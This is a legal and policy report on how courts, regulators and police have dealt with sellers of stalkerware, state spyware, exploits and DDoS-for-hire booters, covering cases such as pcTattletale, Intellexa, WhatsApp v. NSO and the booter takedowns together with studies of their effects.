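Hammad Akbar, a Pakistani businessman, sold StealthGenie, an app that recorded calls and read messages on a phone without its owner's knowledge. According to his indictment, the company's business plan listed people who suspected a partner of cheating as a target market. He pleaded guilty in 2014. CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* notes that he paid a $500,000 fine and did not go to prison.

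American prosecutors did not convict another stalkerware maker until January 2026, when Bryan Fleming of Michigan pleaded guilty under section 2512. Fleming's program, pcTattletale, made a video of whatever the victim did on a phone or computer, and the buyer watched it online. Federal agents had been investigating it since June 2021, along with more than 100 other stalkerware websites.

In a YouTube video, Fleming recommended the program for catching a dishonest spouse and said that "they won't be able to see it". An agent then approached him, posing as a marketer who would promote the program for a commission. The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution* describes four advertising banners that Fleming sent the agent, including one that offered the "#1 catch a cheater spy app". Fleming explained in an email that more women wanted to catch their men than the reverse.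 Days later the same agent wrote to him as a customer who wanted to put the program on her boyfriend's phone, and Fleming offered to help.

Fleming's emails contained similar exchanges with real customers. In 2019 one worried that the purchase would appear on her boyfriend's credit card statement. He told her that she could have it show up as a "generic computer scan".

The pcTattletale website warned customers against unlawful use. A disclaimer may help a seller whose other conduct is consistent with it, but this one appeared alongside a boast of having helped "thousands of spouses". The advertising was especially useful to the prosecution because many monitoring programs have lawful versions, such as those that parents install on a child's phone, and Fleming's banners and videos left little doubt that he was selling his program for unlawful use.

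The stalkerware maker received a $5,000 fine and no prison time beyond the one day he had already served, according to Smalley's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time*. The agent had paid $99.99 for a subscription, so about fifty such sales would have covered the fine. The business suffered more from a data breach that exposed more than 138,000 customers, after which it closed in 2024.

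Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation expected the conviction to frighten other American operators, though many stalkerware companies are abroad. She said that only a handful of the companies had suffered any consequences. She and the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives counted 17 stalkerware products on the market in 2025, down from 20 in 2021, a decline that began before Fleming's plea.

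Because Akbar and Fleming pleaded guilty, the courts also did not decide how much lawful use a monitoring program needs before its design stops being "primarily useful" for spying. Of the sellers whom American courts convicted in these cases, from Yücel to Fleming, only Bondars went to trial before a jury. Prosecutors can cite the pleas to show what has worked in negotiations, but the pleas would be of little help to a judge deciding a disputed case.

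### A ban instead of a prosecution

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against a stalkerware company without proving a crime. SpyFone sold software for secretly watching other people's devices and misled customers about its data security. In 2021 its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, settled with the FTC and agreed never again to sell, license or market monitoring products. He later asked the agency to cancel or loosen the order, but it refused on 8 December 2025, noting that he had accepted the terms voluntarily and knowingly, according to EPIC's *FTC Denies Stalkerware CEO’s Attempt to Evade Consent Decree* (2025).

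Such a ban may do more for victims than Fleming's sentence. It bars a person from the whole trade, and the FTC can return to court if he violates it. The agency also does not have to prove what he intended. But a civil order carries less public condemnation than a conviction, and it is hard to enforce against a seller in another country.

### Coinhive

In nearly all these cases the product's ability to run unseen counted against the seller. Japan's Supreme Court has held that this alone is not enough to convict. In 2017 a web designer added a script called Coinhive to his site without telling visitors. It used their processors to earn cryptocurrency while they read. Prosecutors charged him under a 2011 law that Japan had passed to join the Budapest Convention. The law punishes people who make, supply or keep programs that run against a computer user's intentions and give "improper" instructions.

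The trial court acquitted him, an appeals court convicted him and fined him 100,000 yen, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court acquitted him again. The judges agreed that the script ran against visitors' intentions, since they had no chance to consent, but found that it was not improper. They reasoned that it slowed visitors' computers so little that they would hardly have noticed, that it was comparable to scripts that display advertisements, and that websites need some way to earn money.

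The designer had used the script but did not sell it. The ruling also protects people who make or supply programs, because the requirement that a program be improper applies to them too. They cannot rely on it for every version of a product, because the judges considered the script as the designer had set it up, with a limit on how much of a visitor's processor it could use.

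## 2013–2026: State spyware vendors and exploit brokers

State spyware vendors sell far more powerful products than Bryan Fleming's stalkerware, which cost suspicious partners about a hundred dollars a subscription. Their customers are police forces and intelligence agencies, which often pay millions. An executive of NSO Group, an Israeli vendor, testified in 2024 that its spyware Pegasus could get "unlimited access to targets' mobile devices" and secretly switch on the microphone and camera, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025).

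Secrecy counted heavily against Fleming, but police who tap a suspect's phone have a good reason to want secrecy. Actions against these vendors have therefore mostly not relied on the tool offences. Prosecutors have charged vendors with the break-ins themselves, companies have sued them, and governments have required export licences and imposed sanctions. In the best-known case against an exploit seller, American prosecutors used a law against stealing trade secrets.

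### Why the tool offences rarely fit

A tool offence depends on an actual or potential crime. Under Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the seller must intend the customer to commit an act such as breaking into a computer "without right", and a detective with a valid warrant has that right. Germany's section 202c does not cover a program written for lawful interception, because such a program has no criminal purpose. In the United States, the CFAA does not apply to lawfully authorised investigations by American police and intelligence agencies, and section 2512 exempts their contractors.

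Suppose a vendor sells spyware to an interior ministry, which uses it on forty drug traffickers with warrants and on a journalist without one. Spying on the journalist would be a crime in most countries. But the vendor built the product for lawful interception, advertised it to police and banned misuse in the contract, so it does well on the purpose and marketing tests. The case then depends on what the vendor knew about this customer, and much of that evidence is in the ministry's files. If the ministry is abroad, prosecutors in the vendor's country can't search those files, and their own government may have licensed the sale.

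Britain's belief offence could in principle cover a vendor who sells to a ministry after reading reports that it hacks journalists. But the prosecutor would have to prove what the vendor believed, and would in effect be accusing a foreign government of a crime.

### The Athens verdict

Greek prosecutors charged the sellers with the intrusions. In March 2022 the journalist Thanasis Koukakis discovered that his phone was infected with Predator, spyware from a group of companies called Intellexa. Four months later Nikos Androulakis, an opposition leader, learned that he had also been targeted, according to Amnesty International's *Greece*. The list of targets eventually grew to 87 people, and the head of the Greek intelligence service, EYP, and a senior aide to the prime minister had to resign, according to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping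 scandal*.

On 26 February 2026 a misdemeanour court in Athens convicted four people:

- Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer who founded Intellexa;
- Sara Hamou, his business partner and former wife, who specialised in offshore companies;
- Felix Bitzios, a former deputy administrator and shareholder of Intellexa;
- Yiannis Lavranos, a Greek businessman whose company, Krikel, allegedly bought Predator.

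*Predatorgate*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, lists the main offences: interfering with a personal data filing system, violating the confidentiality of calls and conversations, and unlawful access to an information system or data. All three concern spying rather than supplying a tool. The court therefore held people from the vendor's side responsible for break-ins, although nobody has established in court who chose the targets.

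Dilian told the Greek news site Inside Story that Intellexa supplied only authorised governments and law enforcement bodies, and that "National agencies define the targets and execute the operation without our knowledge." The Greek government has consistently denied buying or using Predator, and Supreme Court prosecutors cleared the intelligence service and state officials in 2024.

Dilian's account and the government's contradict each other. If no Greek agency bought Predator, then the spyware went to private people, who cannot lawfully intercept calls, and the defence that the vendor served an authorised customer fails. If an agency did buy it, the defence is stronger but still incomplete, because the spying took place in 2020 and 2021 and, according to EDRi, Greek law has allowed state authorities to use spyware since 2022. A vendor that sells spyware to an agency before the law allows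 the agency to use it can hardly assume that the use will be lawful.

The claim that the vendor knew nothing is also open to doubt. Zacharias Kesses, a lawyer for the victims, says Intellexa staff left digital traces in a classified document about cooperation between two secret services. He also says a company vehicle entered one of EYP's most secret sites, as reported in Dnews' *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»: «Μην κάνεις μήνυση και εδώ είμαστε»* (2026). If he is right, these details support Dilian's account of who the customer was but make it harder to believe that the company simply handed over a product and left.

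The court counted each target separately and sentenced each defendant to 126 years and eight months, but none can serve more than eight years because the offences were misdemeanours. The judges suspended the sentences pending appeal, so all four defendants remain free, according to The Record's *Intellexa founder, three others sentenced to 8 years in prison*. The court also sent the file back to prosecutors to examine possible felonies, including espionage, according to Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty*.

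In July 2026 eight victims sued Intellexa and people they linked to it for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026). That month Kesses reported that Dilian had sued a victim for defamation and had said in the court papers that he lawfully sold Predator to the Greek state. Skai.gr's *ΠΑΣΟΚ και ΣΥΡΙΖΑ ζητούν παρέμβαση της Δικαιοσύνης για τους ισχυρισμούς Ντίλιαν* (2026) reports that two opposition parties then demanded an investigation. Koukakis has taken his own complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, according to Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026).

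EDRi calls the verdict the first criminal conviction of spyware vendor executives in the European Union. In Spain, victims' complaints have led to indictments of executives of NSO and of the company behind Candiru, another spyware product, but not yet to convictions.

### WhatsApp v. NSO

NSO also blamed its customers when the messaging service WhatsApp sued it in California. In 2019 WhatsApp found that somebody had used its servers to attack about 1,400 phones. NSO had reverse-engineered the WhatsApp app and built a modified version, which its customers used to send messages that passed through WhatsApp's servers, brought back details of the target phone's operating system and memory, and installed Pegasus. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024) describes the attack.

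WhatsApp sued under the CFAA, which allows civil claims as well as prosecutions. NSO first argued that it shared the immunity of the governments it served. An appeals court held in 2021 that a private company does not share its customers' immunity, and the Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in January 2023 (Lubin, 2025, *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*).

NSO then argued that its clients, not the company, had obtained any information from the phones. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton answered that the CFAA also makes people who conspire in an offence liable, so she didn't have to decide exactly who had operated the spyware, although the evidence suggested that it was mostly NSO. A WhatsApp filing cited an executive's testimony to support its claim that "NSO's customers' role is minimal", according to The Record's *Judge rules NSO Group is liable for spyware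 hacks*. NSO executives admitted in their depositions that the company controlled how Pegasus got onto a phone and extracted the data.

Hamilton inferred NSO's intent from its redesign of Pegasus to get round WhatsApp's fix for the vulnerability it had been using. An executive who was asked whether NSO still worked on getting round WhatsApp's security replied, "this is our business." Prosecutors of small sellers such as Taylor Huddleston needed chat logs to show intent, but when a vendor keeps adapting its product to enter a particular company's servers, the adaptations are themselves evidence of intent.

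The ruling is a less useful precedent than WhatsApp's victory suggests. NSO disobeyed orders to produce its source code, offering a version that only Israeli citizens could inspect, and only in Israel. Hamilton punished it by assuming some disputed facts in WhatsApp's favour. Lubin argues that this let her avoid difficult questions, such as when an American court may judge a foreign vendor. She also wrote very little about the customers, and did not analyse what NSO and each government had agreed to do, which a criminal court would have to examine before convicting anyone of conspiracy.

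In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its losses and $167,254,000 in punitive damages against NSO. Hamilton held that the Constitution limited the punitive damages to nine times the losses, and cut them to $4,002,471. A higher multiple would have required "particularly egregious" conduct, and she thought courts had not yet seen enough smartphone surveillance cases to decide that NSO's conduct met that standard. NSO owed $4,447,190 in total.

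The injunction worried NSO more than the damages did. It bars the company from targeting WhatsApp, reverse-engineering its code or opening accounts on it, and requires NSO to delete code related to the service. NSO said the order could put it out of business. But the injunction does not apply to NSO's government customers, who were not defendants, or to Meta's other services.

NSO appealed in November 2025, and the next month Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, as Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) reports. The appeal was still pending on 20 May 2026, when the Committee to Protect Journalists and ten other groups filed a brief supporting WhatsApp, according to CPJ (2026).

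WhatsApp has already had trouble enforcing the injunction. It told the judge that it had found 23 new accounts with signs of NSO testing, but would not explain in detail how it had recognised them, because spyware companies could use the explanation to hide. In October 2026 Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt and said WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for fear of revealing its defences. To prove how a spyware vendor got in, a company may have to reveal information that helps the vendor avoid detection in future.

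### Amesys and Nexa

French campaigners wanted courts to treat vendors as accomplices in what governments did with intercepted messages. The French company Amesys supplied Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with a system for monitoring internet traffic. Human rights groups filed a complaint in 2011, and Libyans later testified that interrogators had tortured them and confronted them with their own messages. Nexa Technologies, which took over the business, sold a surveillance system to Egypt in 2014.

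In 2021 investigating judges in Paris placed both companies and four executives under formal investigation, a step that can lead to trial. Both cases concerned complicity in torture, and the Nexa case also concerned complicity in enforced disappearance. An appeals court annulled several of these measures in late 2022. Neither case had led to a conviction by the time of the Athens verdict, more than fourteen years after the first complaint.

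The charge matches the harm better than any tool offence could, but it is very hard to prove. Prosecutors must connect a monitoring system to the torture of particular people and show what the vendor knew. French law is fairly favourable to prosecutors on the question of knowledge. In a 2021 case about the cement company Lafarge's payments to armed groups in Syria, France's highest court held that an accomplice to crimes against humanity must know of the crimes and help with them, but need not share the perpetrators' aim. If judges apply the same approach to surveillance vendors, the customer knowledge test will matter much more in France than it does in the United States.

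### The 2013 control on intrusion software

Export licensing lets officials act before harm happens. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty states, including Russia, that agree on lists of goods whose export each member should control. The lists include "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 the members added two kinds of surveillance technology. France had proposed controls on systems for monitoring internet traffic, like the one Amesys sold to Libya, and Britain had proposed controls on intrusion software.

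The entry defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal execution path so that the program ran instructions from outside.

The members controlled the systems and programs that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. A police force's Pegasus console, for example, would need an export licence. The members did not control intrusion software itself, such as the copy of Pegasus on a suspect's phone. Otherwise a victim who carried an infected phone across a border might have counted as exporting it.

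The United States proposed its version in May 2015, and security researchers objected strongly. Almost every exploit makes a program follow an abnormal path, so the definition covered much of what researchers wrote. The control on development technology could also cover an explanation of how a flaw works. A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product might therefore need a licence to tell the company about it, and perhaps another to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office. Google said it could need thousands of licences. The researchers mainly objected that attackers and defenders exchange the same information, and that attackers would not apply for licences.

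The Commerce Department shelved the proposal, and the United States renegotiated the text with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. They kept programs for creating or delivering intrusion software on the list, but narrowed the broad wording about operating or communicating with such software to "command and control" and exempted ordinary updates.

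This was an improvement because it protected the exchange of information that defenders depend on, but it did not settle every case. Officials still have to consider who receives an exploit and why, because a researcher who sends one to the software's maker is disclosing a flaw, but selling the same exploit to a broker is not disclosure.

### What a licence makes the seller find out

American rules based on the revised text took effect in March 2022. A firm can send the controlled tools to customers in most countries without applying for a licence, though limits are tighter for countries such as Russia and China. The firm needs a licence for any country if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission.

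The European Union rewrote its export rules in 2021 and extended them to some unlisted surveillance products. If exporters' own checks show that a customer intends to use such a product for internal repression or serious human rights violations, they must tell the authorities, who decide whether the export needs a licence. Exporters also need a licence if the authorities warn them of such a use.

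These rules remove much of the advantage that Britain's section 3A gives a seller who never wonders about his customers. An exporter applying for a licence must say who the buyer is and what the buyer will do with the product. Exporting without a licence, or lying to get one, can be an offence even if nobody misuses the product. American export law also treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them.

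The European duty is weaker because it depends on what the exporter's checks find. A company that checks its customers only superficially may find nothing it has to report.

The case against FinFisher, a Munich spyware company, shows the practical advantage of a licensing offence. In May 2023 prosecutors charged four former executives with supplying surveillance software to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence, under a January 2015 contract worth about €5 million. Four organisations had filed a complaint in 2019 after researchers found FinFisher's spyware on a website aimed at supporters of the Turkish opposition.

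The prosecutors have to prove that the software was exported without a licence and that the executives intended this. They do not have to show that Turkish agents tortured anyone, or even that they used the software unlawfully. This makes the case much simpler than the one against Amesys, but it also means that a conviction would establish little about what happened to the victims. FinFisher's companies filed for insolvency in 2022, and EDRi reports that no executive has been convicted.

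A licence can also protect a vendor. Officials who approve a sale may care more about an alliance than about a foreign journalist, and the vendor can then point to their approval. Israel requires its spyware companies to get export licences, and campaigners sued there to have NSO's revoked, but lost.

### Blacklists and sanctions

The United States has also acted against vendors over sales that another government had allowed. In November 2021 it put NSO and Candiru on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. It said it did so because they had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it against journalists, activists, officials and others. In 2024 it announced visa restrictions on people involved in misusing spyware and imposed financial sanctions on Dilian, Hamou and others connected with Intellexa.

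Officials can take these steps without a trial or proof that the vendor intended a crime, so sanctions are quicker than prosecution and easier to use against a company abroad. A later administration can also reverse them without explaining itself to a judge. In December 2025 the Trump administration lifted the sanctions on Hamou and two other Intellexa executives, but not on Dilian. The Athens court convicted Hamou less than three months later.

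Sanctions on a vendor don't necessarily stop people from using its spyware either. According to ICIJ, somebody used Intellexa's Predator spyware to hack the phone of Teixeira Cândido, an Angolan journalist, in May 2024, two months after the first sanctions on Intellexa.

### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Spyware vendors need exploits, and some buy them from brokers. The Russian broker Operation Zero publicly offers to buy zero-day exploits and has said its customers include the Russian government, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*. One of its suppliers from 2022 to 2025 was Peter Williams, an Australian who worked for Trenchant. Trenchant is part of the American defence contractor L3Harris and develops exploits that it sells only to the US government and its allies.

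Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. Williams copied it to a portable drive, removed anything that identified him or the company, and sent it to Operation Zero under the name John Taylor. He signed a separate contract for each tool. The first was for about $240,000, and one in December 2023 promised $2 million.

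The broker paid part of the price once it confirmed the code worked, and more if the code kept working. One contract included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Exploits stop working when the software's maker fixes the flaw they exploit, so buyers pay for maintenance much as customers of ordinary software do.

In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had one of its components. The company opened an internal inquiry and assigned Williams to oversee it. He had discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, so he knew that his buyer might be passing it on, but he kept selling. In June 2025 he agreed to supply another tool for $500,000, and days later he met the FBI to discuss the theft.

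That August, agents confronted him with the evidence and he confessed. In October he pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets, and on 24 February 2026 a judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison. He had taken at least eight exploits or components and received about $1.3 million. The government put his employer's loss at $35 million.

On the same day, the Treasury and State Departments imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates, including the operator of another exploit brokerage and a suspected member of Trickbot, a gang that attacked American hospitals with ransomware. The sanctions freeze any property they have within American jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to do business with them. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this was the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which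 allows sanctions for serious thefts of trade secrets.

### The missing offence of brokering exploits

Prosecutors charged Williams with taking the exploits from his employer, not with supplying them to a hostile state's broker. Trade secret law protects the owner of a secret, in this case the company that had found the flaws and kept them secret, so the people whose phones and computers contained those flaws were not victims of the offence.

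If a researcher in Ohio had found the same flaws on her own in her spare time and sold them to Operation Zero in 2023, she would have stolen nothing. A prosecutor could look for a breach of export rules or charge her with aiding and abetting a break-in. The second charge would require evidence that somebody used her exploit in a crime and that she meant to help, and most of that evidence would probably be in Moscow. Since February 2026, selling to Operation Zero would also breach the sanctions, but they don't cover sales to brokers the government has not named.

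Britain's belief offence is a better fit, because the prosecutor would not have to show that the researcher meant to help someone commit an offence. But a researcher who sells through a broker may not know who the final buyer is. She could say she expected a police force to use the exploit with a warrant, and that claim would be plausible for many brokers.

A specific offence would be difficult to write. Trenchant and Operation Zero both acquire software flaws, hide them from the software's makers and supply them to governments, so the purpose test cannot distinguish them. The marketing test also fails if both openly say that they serve states. They differ in their customers, so a legislature would have to decide which governments are acceptable. It could instead require everyone who finds a flaw to report it to the maker, but that would end the lawful trade too, and governments that use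 exploits are unlikely to support it.

Under a licensing system, officials can judge each buyer, so the criminal law does not need a list of acceptable governments. Prosecutors would also have a simple charge against anyone who sold without a licence. But licensing would do little about a broker in a country that welcomes the business, and a seller who already uses a false name and cryptocurrency is unlikely to apply.

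### The Pall Mall code

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring governments, companies and campaigners together to address the trade in hacking tools and services. At a conference in Paris in April 2025, more than twenty states backed a voluntary code of practice for governments. Israel was not among its first supporters.

The code has four principles: accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. States that support it agree to regulate the trade at home, including through export controls, and to hold people responsible for misuse. They should use hacking tools themselves only where this is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and under independent supervision. They should also share information about irresponsible vendors and avoid penalising legitimate security research.

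The code affects vendors through what governments are willing to buy, and places no direct obligations on them. A state that follows the code should examine a vendor's record before signing a contract, prefer companies that check their customers and respect human rights, and refuse to deal with those that have supplied abusers. Britain and France also planned separate guidance for the industry.

Governments' purchasing power is a sensible tool for regulating companies that sell only to states. A prosecutor has to prove what a vendor knew about a past sale, but a government can refuse to sign a contract until the vendor answers its questions. Lubin favours a binding international framework based on this power, because one country that offers vendors a refuge can undermine everyone else's rules. EDRi wants the European Union to ban both commercial spyware and its use by states, arguing that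 no use of it is compatible with human rights. Lubin considers it undisputed that lawful hacking is useful to the police.

The code fits Lubin's position better than EDRi's, since its supporters intend to keep buying spyware. Its weakness is that it relies on governments to police a trade in which they are the customers. A ministry that wants to spy on a journalist has no reason to scrutinize the vendor, and a vendor that loses its European contracts may find buyers elsewhere who don't scrutinize it either.

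## 2018–2026: What enforcement did to supply and to security research

Action against suppliers is meant to reduce attacks, but researchers can rarely check whether it does, because most victims of spyware never find out about it. The best evidence concerns cruder services called booters, websites that rent out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. In a DDoS attack, many machines flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Many of these attacks leave traces that outsiders can count, so researchers can compare the numbers before and after the police act.

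### Matthew Gatrel and the terms of use

Matthew Gatrel, from Illinois, ran two such businesses. DownThem sold attacks by subscription, and its records showed more than 2,000 registered users and 200,000 attacks, according to *Illinois Man Sentenced to 2 Years in Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California). AmpNode rented servers to people who ran their own booters, including David Bukoski. Gatrel gave FBI agents his databases and admitted that he ran both sites, but he still chose a trial. Krebs on Security (2023) describes the trial as the first proper court test of the claim that running a booter breaks American computer crime law.

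Booter operators often call their sites "stressers" and make customers promise to attack only their own systems. John Dobbs, who ran a large booter called IPStresser, asked customers for a digital signature instead of a ticked box. He told an interviewer that his terms of use protected him from "certain legal consequences". In December 2022, prosecutors charged him with aiding and abetting computer intrusions, and he pleaded not guilty.

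In *United States of America v. Matthew Gatrel and Juan Martinez*, FBI agent Peterson (2018) called such terms "essentially a pretense" and gave two technical reasons. First, booters commonly send small requests to other people's servers, forged so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. A customer who agrees to an attack on his own website cannot agree on behalf of those servers' owners. Second, DownThem offered tools for finding a target's internet address, which the target's owner would already know.

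That was an investigator's opinion, written to support the charges. After a nine-day trial in September 2021, a jury convicted Gatrel on three counts, and he was later sentenced to two years in prison. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in *United States of America v. Matthew Gatrel* (2023). The judges found the evidence overwhelming, citing his bragging about his services, his explanations of their power and his customer support. They did not mention terms of use, so the ruling gives such terms no weight but does not establish that they are always worthless. Gatrel's case would have been a poor test of such terms anyway, because he sometimes attacked a prospective customer's chosen victim himself to show that the product worked.

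The judges also eased a problem British prosecutors had faced with Mudd, whose customers had launched too many attacks to trace one by one. Gatrel's jurors had to agree that he had damaged or tried to damage at least ten computers within a year, but not on which ten. The decision is not a binding precedent.

Allison Nixon, the researcher who had doubted Taylor Huddleston's account of NanoCore, told Krebs on Security that a booter can operate legally only if it verifies that the customer owns the target. A booter could check this before every attack because attacks run through its own system, but the seller of a downloadable program can't check targets once the customer has a copy.

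### Counting attacks after a takedown

*Booting the Booters* (2019), by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, measured what happened after police acted against booters. Its main data came from honeypots, computers that imitate the vulnerable servers booters exploit and that record each attempt to use them. It also used the running totals of attacks that booters publish to impress customers. A few operators had plainly inflated their totals, but statistical tests on the ten busiest sites found no sign of invented data, and the totals dropped at the same times as the honeypot counts.

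The researchers modelled weekly honeypot counts from June 2016 to April 2019. In simplified form, their model was:

log(expected attacks) = constant + trend + season + effect of the intervention

The seasonal part matters because attacks rise during school holidays. For the FBI's action at Christmas 2018, the estimated effect was −0.393. Since e to the power of −0.393 is about 0.675, attacks were roughly 32 per cent below the number expected without the intervention. The model found five significant drops:

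| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Seizure of Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software and other events, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and charges three men, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

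Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell well below the trend, then matched these to events in the news. This makes it easier to find a plausible cause for a chance dip, and they don't claim to have proved causation. The differences between countries make their account more convincing. After police seized Webstresser, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but more than doubled in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation. The researchers think the additional Dutch attacks were reprisals.

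They concluded that court cases had no consistent effect and that the broadest disruptions lasted longest. The longest reduction came after HackForums, the forum where Huddleston sold NanoCore, closed its booter section following a phone call between an FBI agent and the forum's owner. Customers lost the place where they found and compared booters, and nobody had to prove what any seller intended.

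The December 2018 seizures immediately took seven booters offline, including two of the three largest. The third ended up with about 60 per cent of the market as it recovered. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the same operation using traffic from two internet providers and a major exchange point, where networks connect to each other. It too found only a temporary reduction, and one booter soon resumed business at a new address.

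From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency tried to deter customers by buying Google adverts. People in Britain who searched for booters saw a warning that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while those on American targets kept rising. Growth in Britain resumed within a few months of the campaign's end. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, less than an international investigation would.

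### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

American, British and Dutch police then tried a larger operation. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked the operation's effects using two honeypot networks, attack alerts from the security company NETSCOUT and weekly figures from 207 booters. They also hosted the warning page shown to visitors to the seized sites, so they could count people still looking for a booter.

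| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11, of which nine had returned after the first seizure |
| Returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks | Down 20–40% | No significant change |
| Duration | About six weeks at most | None |

The first wave took down about half of the booters then operating. The six-week fall in attacks that followed may overstate the takedown's effect, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Two of the four data sources also showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the measured fall as an upper limit on the effect.

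The booters that returned set up new sites, which attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the old ones, and 23 of the booters seized in the first wave never came back. One operator told his channel that the income was risky and unsustainable. The seizures hurt many individual sellers, but the total number of attacks recovered, probably because customers moved to new booters or other methods.

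The police also tried to make customers distrust the market. The National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned people who registered, and later revealed that it had done so. HackForums users became much less likely to believe that booters were legal or that the police ignored them than they had been five years earlier. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) argues that enforcement would succeed if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and became niche services for committed criminals. That is a reasonable aim, though committed criminals may choose more damaging targets.

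The Hacker News (2026) reports that police seized another 53 booter domains in April 2026. American authorities and their partners also disrupted Aisuru and Kimwolf, two networks of hijacked devices that powered attacks for hire. Akamai, a company that helped, estimates that the networks had used between one and four million devices.

### Services and files

These results depend on booters' need for other companies to supply their web addresses, servers and payment services. One American registrar, Namecheap, had sold 82 per cent of the domains seized in the first wave. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to earlier research that Collier and colleagues cite.

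A downloaded program can run without any of these suppliers, and enforcement can even help spread it. Mirai is software that hijacks devices and uses them for attacks. In September 2016 its author posted the source code on HackForums, apparently because he feared arrest and wanted an innocent explanation for having a copy. Three weeks later, somebody used Mirai to attack Dyn, an internet infrastructure company, which made Twitter and Netflix unavailable to many users. One booter operator who quit after the 2022 seizures likewise offered his source code for sale.

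Remote access tools fall between these cases, since customers install a program but may need the seller's server to check their licences. In November 2019 Europol announced that an Australian-led operation had shut down Imminent Monitor, a remote access tool with more than 14,500 buyers in 124 countries. Police arrested 13 of its most prolific users, and Europol said buyers could no longer use the program. The operation clearly succeeded against this product, but it is not evidence of how many buyers switched to another.

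The NanoCore case suggests that enforcement can have little effect on supply once copies circulate freely. Criminals already had pirated copies, so imprisoning Huddleston could not take NanoCore out of circulation. CISA and its Australian counterpart still listed it among the leading malware strains of 2021.

The finding that half the seized booters returned within days therefore cannot be a forecast for downloadable tools, because a file already in circulation has no downtime to measure. Police may still be able to cut off updates, customer support and the places where newcomers find the file. The HackForums result gives some reason to think this would help, but that forum's customers still needed a working booter, whereas people who already have a program can keep using it.

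### What case counts leave out

Counts of prosecutions under Britain's section 3A and Germany's section 202c miss much of the enforcement. The operator of Netspoof, a British booter, pleaded guilty to six charges under the Computer Misuse Act and four under the Serious Crime Act, which contains the offence of encouraging or assisting crime. Mudd admitted two computer misuse offences and money laundering. A count for one section would therefore not show how many suppliers the police had stopped. In Germany, the federal police's annual cybercrime reports have combined section 202c with the offences of spying on and intercepting data, which hides the number of toolmakers.

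A low count may mean that the law deters sellers, that sellers work abroad, that prosecutors prefer charges with heavier sentences, or that intent is too hard to prove. Low counts are better evidence that prosecutors are not using the offence against large numbers of security researchers. But they leave out researchers who were investigated but not charged, and those who dropped a project to avoid an investigation.

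### Work that researchers gave up

Some researchers did drop projects. Michael Rossberg, the German lead developer of KisMAC, a program for finding and testing wireless networks, stopped working on it in 2007 because of section 202c. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the export controls on intrusion software. It had planned to buy newly found flaws there and report them to the makers. These cases show that the rules deterred some security work, but not how often, because researchers who decide not to publish an exploit rarely leave a record of that decision.

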